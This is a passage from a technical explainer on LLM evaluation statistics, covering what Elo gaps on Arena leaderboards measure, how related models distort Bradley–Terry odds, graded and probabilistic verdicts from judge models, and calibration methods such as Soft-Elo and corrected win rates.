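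GLM 5.3 was thirtieth that week, with 1,482 ±5. Its 45-point gap to first place implies an expected score of 56.4% for the top model. A user who switched from GLM 5.3 to the top model would still prefer the old model's answer in about 44 of every 100 comparisons, again splitting the ties, and would pay $10 instead of $4.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output. Ranks this far down are uncertain. In the mid-November table, GLM 5.3 was 28th, but its rank could have been anywhere from 15th to 47th based on Arena's intervals.

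Models were much further apart on Arena's front-end board, where users compare web pages and small apps that the models built. IT之家 lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at 1,824 ±16 and Xiaomi's Mimo V2.6 Flash thirtieth at 1,638 ±7. The 186-point gap implies an expected score of 74.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 against Mimo V2.6 Flash.

Scores from the two boards can't be compared directly because each board has its own zero point. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,769 on the front-end board, where it came fourth, and 1,527 on the text board, where it came first. Gaps are easier to compare, since a 100-point lead implies a 64% expected win rate on either board. But the wider spread on the front-end board has at least two possible explanations, either of which would produce more lopsided votes. The models may differ more in how well they build web pages, or users may agree more about which page is better,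 since they can see whether a button works.

### What an Elo gap measures

An Elo gap is an effect size that measures how far a win rate is from 50%, on a scale that stretches out near 0% and 100%. It contains no more information about margin than the votes it is calculated from. The cyclist would lead the bus passenger by 382 Elo points, although she is slower on average. For the three models in the ten-prompt table, a Bradley–Terry fit puts A 24 points above C, although C has the highest average score.

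A small advantage produces a very large gap if voters notice it every time. Suppose a copy of Gemini 4 Carbon gives identical answers but adds a neat one-line summary at the end. If voters prefer the version with the summary in 95 of 100 comparisons, those votes alone put it 512 points ahead. That is twice the distance between Carbon and Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. If it wins all 100, the score gap has no finite estimate, because a larger gap always makes the results slightly more probable. Evaluators then add a penalty for extreme scores, and the estimated gap depends on the size of that penalty.

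In a full arena, the copy would also meet hundreds of other models. A one-line summary would seldom decide the vote against most of them, so the copy would do about as well as the original, and these results would give the two almost equal scores. A single score per model can't represent both these results and the copy's results against the original.

### Where one score per model fails

The economist Gerard Debreu raised a similar objection in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. When people compare the recordings with each other, they notice the few details that differ and mostly agree on which is better. When they compare either recording with something quite different, their choice depends on personal taste. AI companies release many models that closely resemble one another: dated versions of one model, large and small models of one generation, and successive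 generations.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Bradley–Terry scores are inaccurate for such related models. It used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller version, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 direct comparisons with a clear winner. Their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to Elo gaps of 105 and 73 points.

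To measure this across all the models, Bakshi and colleagues labelled every pair by how closely the two were related, before looking at the votes. They then added a multiplier to the formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means votes between two models are more one-sided than their scores imply. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

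| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Multiplier, ties dropped (95% interval) | Multiplier, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.10 |
| Other models from one company | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.06 |

The multiplier is larger for more closely related models, as Debreu's example suggests it should be. It is much smaller under Arena's own rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each model, because related models also tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model and in 43% between sizes, against 35% for unrelated models. When voters compare two near-copies, they either see no difference or agree unusually well on which is better. Counting ties as half wins combines these two effects, which partly cancel each other, while Davidson's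 formula separates them.

A shift in voters or prompts explained the effect less well. Such a shift could have made related models look different, because Arena often pairs a new model with its predecessor soon after launch. But the multipliers hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other showed no such effect. A later set of votes on 53 models from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The set was too small to establish each multiplier separately, but the three together were unlikely to be due to chance.

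Thurstone's theory could explain the pattern, because a slightly better model wins votes more reliably when voters' impressions of the gap vary less. A voter who dislikes bullet points marks down both answers if both use them, so the dislike does not affect the comparison. The more features two answers share, the less noise such preferences add. If impressions of unrelated models vary independently, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between impressions of two versions of one model.

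Measurements of the answers support this account. In the 2025 votes, pairs of models with more similar wording had more one-sided results, and once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for wording, the family labels improved predictions very little. In a sample of votes from 2024, similar formatting was a better predictor than similar wording, and the labels still improved predictions. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor than wording or formatting in both sets of votes. These are correlations, and we can't tell from the votes whether the effect arises within each comparison or because different voters want different things.

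The same distance in score can therefore produce different win rates, depending on how easily voters can compare the answers. Llama 3 70B's advantage is easier to see when its opponent is Llama 3 8B, even though the model itself is no better. An Elo gap reflects both the difference between two models and how consistently people judge it, much as Thurstone had warned with his three handwriting specimens.

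This has little effect on the leaderboard as a whole. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores from 2023 and 2024 for family relations, models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two versions or sizes of the same model changed order. The scores depend mostly on votes between unrelated models, which made up about 89% of the total.

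Ameli and colleagues had earlier proposed a more flexible remedy, which estimates a covariance between models so that any pair, related or not, can be more or less decisive than usual. But these unusual pairs have to be identified from the votes alone. When Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models whose votes they had held back, it predicted the results slightly worse than plain Bradley–Terry. Their own correction, which needs only six extra numbers, did better, mostly because it predicted ties well. Plain scores had also left the odds between related models about 9% too close to even on the log scale, and the correction removed roughly half of that error. When they applied the correction unchanged to newer models, they couldn't establish that it still improved the odds.

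A leaderboard is least accurate for related models, such as a company's new version and the old one it hopes to beat. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct comparisons gave the win rate between two related models to within a typical error of 3 percentage points. An estimate from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes it used.

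## Asking judges how strong their preference is

The most direct way to find out how much better one answer is than another is to ask the judge. The judge can choose from grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", or score each answer so that one score can be subtracted from the other. Either way, the margin comes from the judge and doesn't have to be inferred from how often a model wins. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers did much the same by stating amounts of money.

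A grade is only useful if a judge can give it consistently, and it needs a number before anyone can average it.

### Turning grades into numbers

Arena-Hard's judge model chooses among five verdicts: A is much better, A is slightly better, the two are about equal, B is slightly better, or B is much better. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that introduced the benchmark, explains that big losses were penalized more than small ones, which helped to separate the models. LMSYS fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted verdicts and converted each score into a win rate against the baseline, an early version of GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* kept the five verdicts and the heavier penalty. The benchmark's second version still collects all five verdicts, but a plain win rate does not include how strong each preference is.

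The post doesn't specify the extra weight, and no value is obviously right. Suppose two models, Maple and Oak, are each compared with the same baseline on 100 prompts.

| Verdict | Maple | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Much better than the baseline | 10 | 25 |
| Slightly better | 45 | 20 |
| Tie | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly worse | 25 | 35 |
| Much worse | 10 | 10 |

Here are their results under three ways of counting.

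| Rule | Maple | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Every win counts as 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Even steps (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0) | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Strong verdicts count three times | 57.1% | 58.8% |

If strong verdicts count triple, Oak's 25 strong wins become 75 and its 10 strong losses become 30, so its score is (75 + 20 + 5) / 170. Oak leads under this rule, but Maple leads by about one point with even steps and by ten points if strength is ignored. One strong win cancels one slight loss if strength is ignored, two with even steps, and three if strong verdicts count triple. An evaluator can't tell from the votes which of these is right, so they have to defend their choice of rule on other grounds.

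Real scores also depend on the rule for converting verdicts to numbers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of GPT-4's verdicts on the benchmark's 500 prompts, scores the verdicts in even steps from 0 to 1. On that scale, GPT-4o scores 66.8% and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 66.6%. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, they scored 79.2% and 79.3%. The change of order is within the margin of error of about two points. But both sets of scores use the same prompts and baseline, with GPT-4 as the judge, so the drop of more than 12 points appears to come from the conversion.

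Evenly spaced scores can also blur the difference between how much a model wins by and how often it wins. An arena tool from the chip company NVIDIA converts five-way votes into the same numbers and passes them to Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A slight win counts as 0.75. Suppose one model wins every comparison slightly, while another wins three quarters of its comparisons by a lot and loses the rest by a lot. Both average 0.75, which is a lead of 191 points on the Elo scale. The tool does use "both bad" votes to lower both models' ratings, while a win rate loses that information.

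### One judge's "much better" is another's "slightly better"

LMSYS ran Arena-Hard with two judge models and found that they used the grades differently. Claude 3 Opus was reluctant to call one answer significantly better than another, even when it noticed an error. GPT-4 Turbo gave a much harsher verdict when an error led to a wrong answer, which happened most often in coding and mathematics. The two judges' verdicts were within one step of each other 80% of the time, yet the open model Yi-34B scored 23.1% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 46.6% with Claude 3 Opus.

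Leniency explains only part of that difference, because the two judges sometimes disagreed about what the user wanted. But when strong losses carry extra weight, a judge that rarely gives them raises weak models' scores toward 50%. The rankings from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts also matched human votes better, with an agreement score of 89%, compared with 67% for the other judge.

Judges differ even in how they use a single middle grade. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judge models gave AI agents' use of software tools a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and an automatic check supplied the right answer. When the researchers changed each 0.5 to whichever of 0 or 1 agreed with the check, the new ranking of the judges had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). This conversion exaggerates the effect because it counts every 0.5 as a correct answer. A fairer conversion would still require an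 assumption about what a 0.5 means, and some judges give it far more often than others.

### The same ranking can hide different distances

In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere compared graded and ungraded results for its own model. Annotators saw a prompt and two models' answers in random order. They scored each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), then chose one of five verdicts, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. A full run used about 800 prompts (350 general, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code). On average, 65 annotators contributed to each run.

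Cohere merged slight and strong wins to calculate its published win rates. It reports that using all five grades did not change the ranking of the models, but having the grades made annotators more confident in their choices. That is a reason to offer grades even if the analysis doesn't use them.

The distances between models can still change when their ranking doesn't. On the general prompts, Command A's win rate was 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 61.6% against the larger Llama 3.1 405B, a gap of 7.2 points. Suppose annotators had marked every win and loss against the 70B model as strong and every one against the 405B model as slight. With even steps, the results would be 68.8% and 55.8%, and the gap would grow to 13 points. A different mixture of grades could shrink the gap to almost nothing. Neither change would affect the order. Cohere gives only the merged win rates, so a customer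 can't tell which gap is closer to the truth.

Cohere's result supports ignoring preference strength when an evaluator only needs to rank models that are far apart. It is weaker evidence for close models, whose order is already uncertain. On the general prompts, Command A's win rate was 50.4% against GPT-4o and 49.0% against DeepSeek V3, and with 350 prompts a difference of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

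### Why comparing can beat scoring

A score seems to contain everything that a comparison does, because two scores show which item is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this assumption in seven experiments with paid online workers. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the first group's numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. Five tasks had correct answers.

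| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| People's ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

In the other two tasks, which had no correct answer, workers were also faster when comparing and disagreed with one another less. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, so a direct comparison can be more accurate than one worked out from scores.

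But accuracy isn't the whole matter, because a comparison has only two possible results, while a score out of 100 has many. To find out when the extra detail is worth the extra noise, Shah and colleagues assume that each item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison picks the item with the higher quality after adding noise with standard deviation σ_o to the difference, as in Thurstone's law. For d items and a large number n of answers spread evenly over them, the best possible method has a worst-case average squared error of

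scoring: σ_c² × d/n

comparing: between 0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

Here κ = p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an item at the top of the possible range beats one at the bottom. The value of κ can't exceed ¼, and it is close to zero when the top item almost always beats the bottom one.

The factor d/n appears in every expression, so collecting more answers reduces the error of both methods but doesn't change which one is better. That depends on the noise. Even with the most favourable κ, the theorem guarantees only that comparing is better when σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and that scoring is better when σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ_o. Most real tasks probably fall between these limits, where the theorem doesn't determine which method is better. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known, and measuring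 the noise.

A follow-up estimated the actual quantities in three of the tasks, using five workers for each method and rescaling the results to a known range. For the distances between cities, comparisons had roughly half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, scores had slightly less error (0.350 against 0.358), although comparisons still gave the better ordering. Comparisons can therefore sometimes recover the distances between items more accurately than scores do if the evaluator knows the range from another source, but there is usually no such source for language models.

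### Do judge models have the same problem?

Shah and colleagues studied people, while *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied judge models. Nine judge models made 350,000 judgments, scoring answers from 0 to 5. In a smaller test, four judge models compared 12 AI systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. Each judge made every comparison twice in each presentation order and gave only a preference.

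Anand's main concern is that a judge may consistently score one system higher than other judges would. One judge may like a system's cheerful tone, for example, and will go on liking it however many prompts the evaluator adds. With a single judge and unlimited prompts, the reliability of the scores can therefore rise no higher than

ceiling = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance due to individual judges' likes and dislikes of particular systems. A ceiling of 1 would mean that the choice of judge makes no difference to how the systems compare.

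Pairwise comparison had a higher ceiling than scoring, but its advantage over a good scoring set-up is less certain than its advantage over a poor one. The pairwise ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1. When all nine judges scored on a generic scale, the ceiling was between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the prompts. Those nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling for scores rose to 0.80 on prompts from MT-Bench, an older benchmark that scores answers one at a time, and to 0.92 on prompts from Arena-Hard. The pairwise estimate is based on only 11 systems, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models. Without the oldest systems, it was 0.954 to 0.974, and the interval for one of those estimates went down to 0.824.

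Better instructions also made scores more reliable. When Anand replaced the generic scale with MT-Bench's instructions, ten-point scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the ceiling on the same prompts rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3.

The order of the answers biases comparisons, a problem that separate scores avoid. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. Anand also collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, and the bias is 1.23 times their median of 7.0 points. Running every comparison in both orders cancels the average bias, but only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling for order. Even with both orders, the method could reliably detect only differences of about 10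 points or more when it used one judge and 500 prompts.

High reliability also doesn't guarantee that the judges are right. Judge models often learn from similar data and may all prefer longer answers. If they do, they will agree with one another and make the same mistake. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging several judges' scores can leave such shared errors in place or amplify them. Its method estimates the shared influences separately from quality, but this requires an assumption about which of the patterns it finds represents quality.

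Anand's pairwise test and the experiments by Shah and colleagues compared scoring with picking a winner. Neither tested graded verdicts such as "slightly better" and "much better". Graded verdicts may preserve some of the advantage of comparing, because the judge still sees the two answers side by side, but the judge also has to place the difference on a scale.

### False precision and the calibrated win rate

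If a judge's scores are 0.86 and 0.81, the gap of 0.05 may be just noise. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) calls this false precision and argues that discarding an unreliable margin loses little information. Its example is a public set of 480 answers scored by both GPT-4.1 nano, the cheap judge, and GPT-5, the trusted one. GPT-4.1 nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, and its scores correlated only 0.39 with GPT-5's. But when Sood paired the answers and looked only at which scored higher, the two judges agreed on 73.6% of the pairs, excluding those that GPT-4.1 nano had scored equally.

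Most of those pairs combined answers to different prompts, but Sood also had 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 nano rated 23 of them as ties and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26, or 85%. Eighteen of those 26 involved a model set up to be unhelpful, and GPT-4.1 nano agreed with GPT-5 on all of them. It agreed on four of the remaining eight, no better than chance. The sample is tiny, but it gives little reason to think that a judge with poor scores will be a good judge of close pairs.

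In Sood's proposed estimator, the cheap judge scores both models' answers to every prompt, and a trusted judge labels the winner on a small sample. The evaluator uses that sample to learn how the chance of winning depends on the gap in the cheap judge's scores, for example with the curve that Gölz and colleagues use for voters, with scores in place of utilities. The evaluator then applies the curve to all the other prompts and averages the results. In Sood's data, the curve's steepness parameter β was 4.26, so a gap of 0.05 means a 55% chance of winning and a gap of 0.5 means 89%. The evaluator can therefore keep small gaps, because the curve treats them as almost ties.

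The method uses the size of the gap as evidence of which model won, so it still estimates how often the trusted judge would prefer A. Its accuracy depends on the small sample of trusted labels, and a curve learned on coding prompts may be wrong for medical ones. Sood also accepts that win rates are not enough for setting safety thresholds or weighing costs against benefits, which require an absolute quantity. An evaluator could use similar steps to estimate an average margin, but the trusted labels would then need a meaningful scale.

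A coarse scale can also hide differences that a judge can detect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge model used only about 20 different scores. The paper attributes many of the ties that a direct comparison could break to this rounding. Adding decimal places to the scale won't necessarily help if the judge keeps giving the same score, such as 0.85.

### When a grade adds information

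Grades are most reliable when judges share a clear idea of what they are grading. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how consistently groups of people and groups of judge models scored the same items from 0 to 5. On a consistency measure where 1 is perfect, judge models reached 0.96 and people 0.95 for the toxicity of short texts. For the quality of open-ended answers, people reached 0.90 and judge models only 0.63, and for summaries, people reached 0.93 and judge models 0.57. A judge model's grade is more trustworthy for a narrow, well-defined property than for overall quality, which is encouraging for scales that record how severe a harm is.

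The wording of the question also affects whether a judge is reporting the margin ("How much better is it?") or its certainty ("How sure are you?"). Judge models don't report their certainty well. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared search results by relevance, and the confidence they stated was almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

If judges can't place a margin on a scale, an evaluator can ask them to compare two margins. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing a judge two pairs of answers, each with a known winner, and asking which preference is stronger. A judge might struggle to rate a corrected drug dose at 4 out of 5, but can easily say that it matters more than a corrected comma. The researchers use these judgments to train models, treating the margin in the weaker pair as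 a minimum for the margin in the stronger one. On held-out pairs, one version of the method picked the preferred answer about 8 percentage points more often than the next-best method, and it even beat training on the original margins. But the researchers derived the labels in that experiment from existing scores, so it doesn't show how reliably people would judge which preference is stronger.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a test needs fewer prompts when it uses Arena-Hard's marks for slight and clear preferences. This is the best sign that the grades carry information, but it shows how quickly a test finds the better model, not how much better that model is. A strong mark could help simply because the judge is surer of the winner.

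An evaluator can run a small trial to check whether a judge's grades reflect its certainty, the size of the difference between responses, or both. The judge grades a sample of pairs in both orders, and the evaluator checks whether "much better" verdicts keep the same winner more often than "slightly better" ones. If they do, the grades at least reflect certainty. To test whether they also reflect the size of the difference, the evaluator needs experts who haven't seen the grades to rate how much each difference matters in practice. If the differences in "much better" pairs matter no more than those in "slightly better" pairs, giving "much better" verdicts more weight only adds noise. If they do matter more, the evaluator can publish the number of verdicts at each grade alongside the win rate, so that readers can apply their own weights, such as letting one strong loss cancel three slight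 wins.

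## Using a judge model's probabilities instead of its verdicts

Before a judge model writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each letter, and an evaluator who records only the letter loses that information. A probabilistic win rate keeps it:

probabilistic win rate = sum of p / number of comparisons

Here p is the probability that the model's answer is better. An ordinary win rate is the special case in which every p is 1, ½ or 0.

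Suppose a judge compares two models, A and B, on three prompts.

| Prompt | Soft label (probability that A is better) | Hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A wins 67% of the time by hard labels and 40% by soft labels, because the hard labels count A's 55% and 60% probabilities as full wins. If the probabilities correctly predict how people vote and 1,000 people vote on each prompt, A will get about 550 + 600 + 50 = 1,200 of the 3,000 votes. So 40% is the better estimate of how often people prefer A, but only if the probabilities are accurate.

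### Reading the probability from the judge's next token

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. If the judge has to reply with a single letter, the evaluator can read the probabilities of the two letters. If "A" gets 0.72, "B" gets 0.18 and other tokens share the rest, then p is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80.

AlpacaEval adopted this method in January 2024. Its first version recorded only which answer the judge preferred. In version 2, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, replied with one token, and the benchmark averaged the judge's probabilities over all prompts. AlpacaEval's documentation calls this average a weighted win rate and says that the new format also, surprisingly, reduced the judge's bias toward long answers.

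Soft labels alone left much of the length bias in place, because a judge that prefers long answers also gives them higher probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, which should score 50% against its own ordinary answers. It scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise. Dubois and colleagues then modelled the judge's log-odds as the sum of three terms, for the model, the difference in length and the prompt, and recalculated the win rates with the length term set to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

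### The mean of a judge's scores

The same idea works when a judge scores each answer separately. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score, or mode, is 7 for both, so an evaluator who reads only the written score sees a tie. The means, however, are 7.4 and 6.2.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and the mode of judges' score distributions on answer pairs for which people had labelled the better answer. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test set. Most of the mode's disadvantage came from ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs in one test set, and on those pairs the mean identified the better answer 72% of the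 time. A 99-point scale did not reduce the ties, as GPT-4o's modes then tied on 20% of the pairs.

Averaging the probabilities also preserves information when a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. If p is 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the two hard verdicts cancel out, but the average of 0.65 still favours the first answer. With the small judge Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. Wang and colleagues also found that judges did best overall when choosing between two options, "A is better" and "B is better", rather than among three or five. So an evaluator who can read the probabilities may not need to ask for grades such as "slightly better".

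Reasoning makes the probabilities less useful. When judges explained themselves before giving a score, the spread of their scores narrowed, which left the mean close to the mode. Without the explanation, the mean was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases where judges gave scores. Small judges that had to name a winner were an exception, and some of them did far worse without reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested only brief explanations and models from 2024, so their advice to skip the reasoning may not suit newer judges that reason at length. But a judge that has reached a verdict by reasoning will probably put nearly all the probability on that verdict.

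### Sure and wrong

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being better, about 70% are better. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual percentages.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured overconfidence in 14 judge models on 350 difficult pairs, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong answer. They obtained each judge's confidence in three ways: asking for it directly, repeating the question ten times and counting how often the judge gave its most common verdict, and reading the token probabilities. GPT-4o was right on about half the pairs. Its calibration error was 39 percentage points when asked directly, 47 with repeated questions and 45 with token probabilities. Repeating the question didn't help because a judge can make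 the same mistake each time.

The two most accurate judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on about 77% of pairs, and their stated confidence was off by about 12 points. Better judges therefore seem to be better calibrated, but even 12 points is larger than most of the differences between leading models. With a badly overconfident judge, nearly every p is close to 0 or 1, so the probabilistic win rate hardly differs from the ordinary one.

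### Soft-Elo, step by step

Kargi and Salinas developed a method called Soft-Elo that doesn't rely on the judge's own statement of confidence. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, learn from human votes how much a given difference in scores is worth. It works like this:

1. A judge model sees a prompt and two answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria: following instructions, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency.
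2. The evaluator averages the six scores for each answer and subtracts one average from the other. Say answer A leads by 1.0.
3. The judge repeats the task with the answers in reverse order. Say A now leads by only 0.2. The average of the two leads, 0.6, is the score difference s.
4. A curve turns s into a probability, p = σ(βs) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)). With β = 0.5, a difference of 0.6 becomes 57%.
5. The evaluator puts p into the usual Bradley–Terry fit in place of the 1, ½ or 0.

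Sood's calibrated win rate uses the same kind of curve, but Soft-Elo uses the probabilities to estimate distances on Arena's scale. Kargi and Salinas choose the β that makes the human votes most probable, using only votes that picked a winner and leaving out every vote on the model they want to rate. For their eight judge models, β ranged from 0.36 to 0.60.

The method was tested on 55 models from Arena, with about 25,000 comparisons for each judge. Each model in turn was treated as new, and its Elo score, estimated from the judge's labels, was compared with its score from human votes. With hard labels, the average error ranged from 27.5 Elo points for the best judge to 63.4 for the worst. With calibrated soft labels, the error fell for every judge, and the average across judges dropped from 45.9 points to 17.9.

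Kargi and Salinas base the uncertainty interval for a new model's estimate on the judge's errors on other models, making it wide enough to cover 90% of those errors. The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide with soft labels, depending on the judge, and 132 to 261 with hard labels. Even the narrowest is about ±37 points, and only 45 points separated first place from thirtieth on Arena's text board in November 2026. Soft-Elo can therefore place a new model in roughly the right part of the table but can't separate it from its neighbours.

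### Why the ranking was right and the distances wrong

The rankings from hard labels already matched the human leaderboard closely, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. Soft labels changed these correlations by about 0.01 at most.

Hard labels can put two models in the right order but get the distance between them wrong. Suppose a judge scores Ash's answer one point above Birch's on 80 prompts and half a point below it on the other 20. Hard labels give Ash an 80% win rate, or a lead of 241 Elo points. With β = 0.5, each win counts as 0.62 of a win and each loss as 0.44, so Ash's win rate is 59% and its lead is 60 points. Ash ranks first either way, but hard labels make its lead four times as large.

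All eight judges stretched the scale in this way. On average, hard labels put the weakest quarter of models 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. People comparing two good answers often disagree or pick the slightly worse one, while a judge model tends to pick the stronger model's answer more consistently. The judges' scores still showed that some of these wins were narrow. The median score difference was 0.61 points when both models were in the top quarter and 1.54 when a top-quarter model met a bottom-quarter one. With β = 0.5, those differences become probabilities of 58% and 68%, whereas a hard label counts both as 100%.

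Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching to this lost information, but another of their tests suggests that the size of each score difference matters less than they imply. They replaced every win with 0.75 and every loss with 0.25, regardless of the size of the score difference. Apart from ties, this moves each win rate halfway toward 50%, so Ash's 80% would become 65%. The average error was 17.5 points, about the same as 17.8 for score-based labels in the same test. Most of the improvement therefore came from not treating any verdict as certain.

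However, Kargi and Salinas picked 0.75 after seeing which value worked best. Counting wins as 0.95 gave an error of 35.4 points, and 0.55 gave 40.9. An evaluator with a new judge wouldn't know which value to use without human votes, whereas Soft-Elo uses votes on other models to learn how much to soften verdicts. The score differences also help show which individual verdicts to trust. When the judge and the human voter both picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time at the smallest differences and 85% of the time at differences above 4.

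The math explains why softening changed the distances but not the order. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge whose probabilities fit a set of Bradley–Terry scores exactly. Dividing all the judge's log-odds by 2 halves every distance between scores but doesn't change the ranking. Real judges are inconsistent, so hard and soft labels can give different rankings. Hard labels sometimes give the better ranking because they discard noise in the probabilities, though they also discard information.

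### Where the calibration breaks down

Soft-Elo partly failed on ComparIA, a French arena. For two judges from the Qwen family, larger score differences hardly predicted better agreement with human voters, and β fell to about 0.13. The method then treated almost every comparison as a near tie. This pulled the models' scores together, which reduced the average error in Elo points, but the rank correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for one judge and from 0.81 to 0.58 for the other. An evaluator who checked only the average error would have thought the method had worked. One of the two judges also picked a different winner in 47% of comparisons when the order of the answers was reversed. An evaluator can check for this warning sign without any human votes.

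For five judges from other families, a β learned on the original Arena data worked almost as well on the French data and on a newer set of Arena models. But the intervals meant to cover 90% of models covered 71% in the newer Arena data and 82% in the French data, until Kargi and Salinas recalculated them with human scores from each new set. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a curve fitted on one task still works on another, and points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested this.

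Using more judges helps only if the evaluator keeps their probabilities. A majority vote among all eight judges had an average error of 56 points, worse than the 48 points for a typical single judge with hard labels, because a vote discards the judges' disagreement. Averaging the eight calibrated probabilities cut the error to 16 points, slightly better than the 18.5 points for a typical single judge with soft labels.

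Qian and colleagues propose a way to combine judges without any human votes. Their method gives each judge its own number, σ_k, and divides every difference between Bradley–Terry scores by it:

chance that judge k prefers i to j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

A judge whose probabilities are noisy or contradictory gets a large σ_k and has less influence. In tests on machine-written texts such as news summaries, this weighting ranked the texts better than a plain average of the judges. But it can't supply the distances that Soft-Elo aims for, because doubling every score and every σ_k leaves all the predictions unchanged. Only human votes can set the scale.

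### Correcting a win rate for the judge's mistakes

Kargi and Salinas point out that changing the judge, which had doubled Yi-34B's win rate on Arena-Hard, also moved Gemini 2.5 from second place (79.0%) to eighth (49.1%).

Even an evaluator who has only hard verdicts can correct for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical testing:

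corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of a model's true wins that the judge labels as wins, and q₀ is the share of its true losses that the judge labels as losses. True wins and losses are those determined by human votes, so the evaluator estimates q₁ and q₀ from a sample that both people and the judge have labeled.

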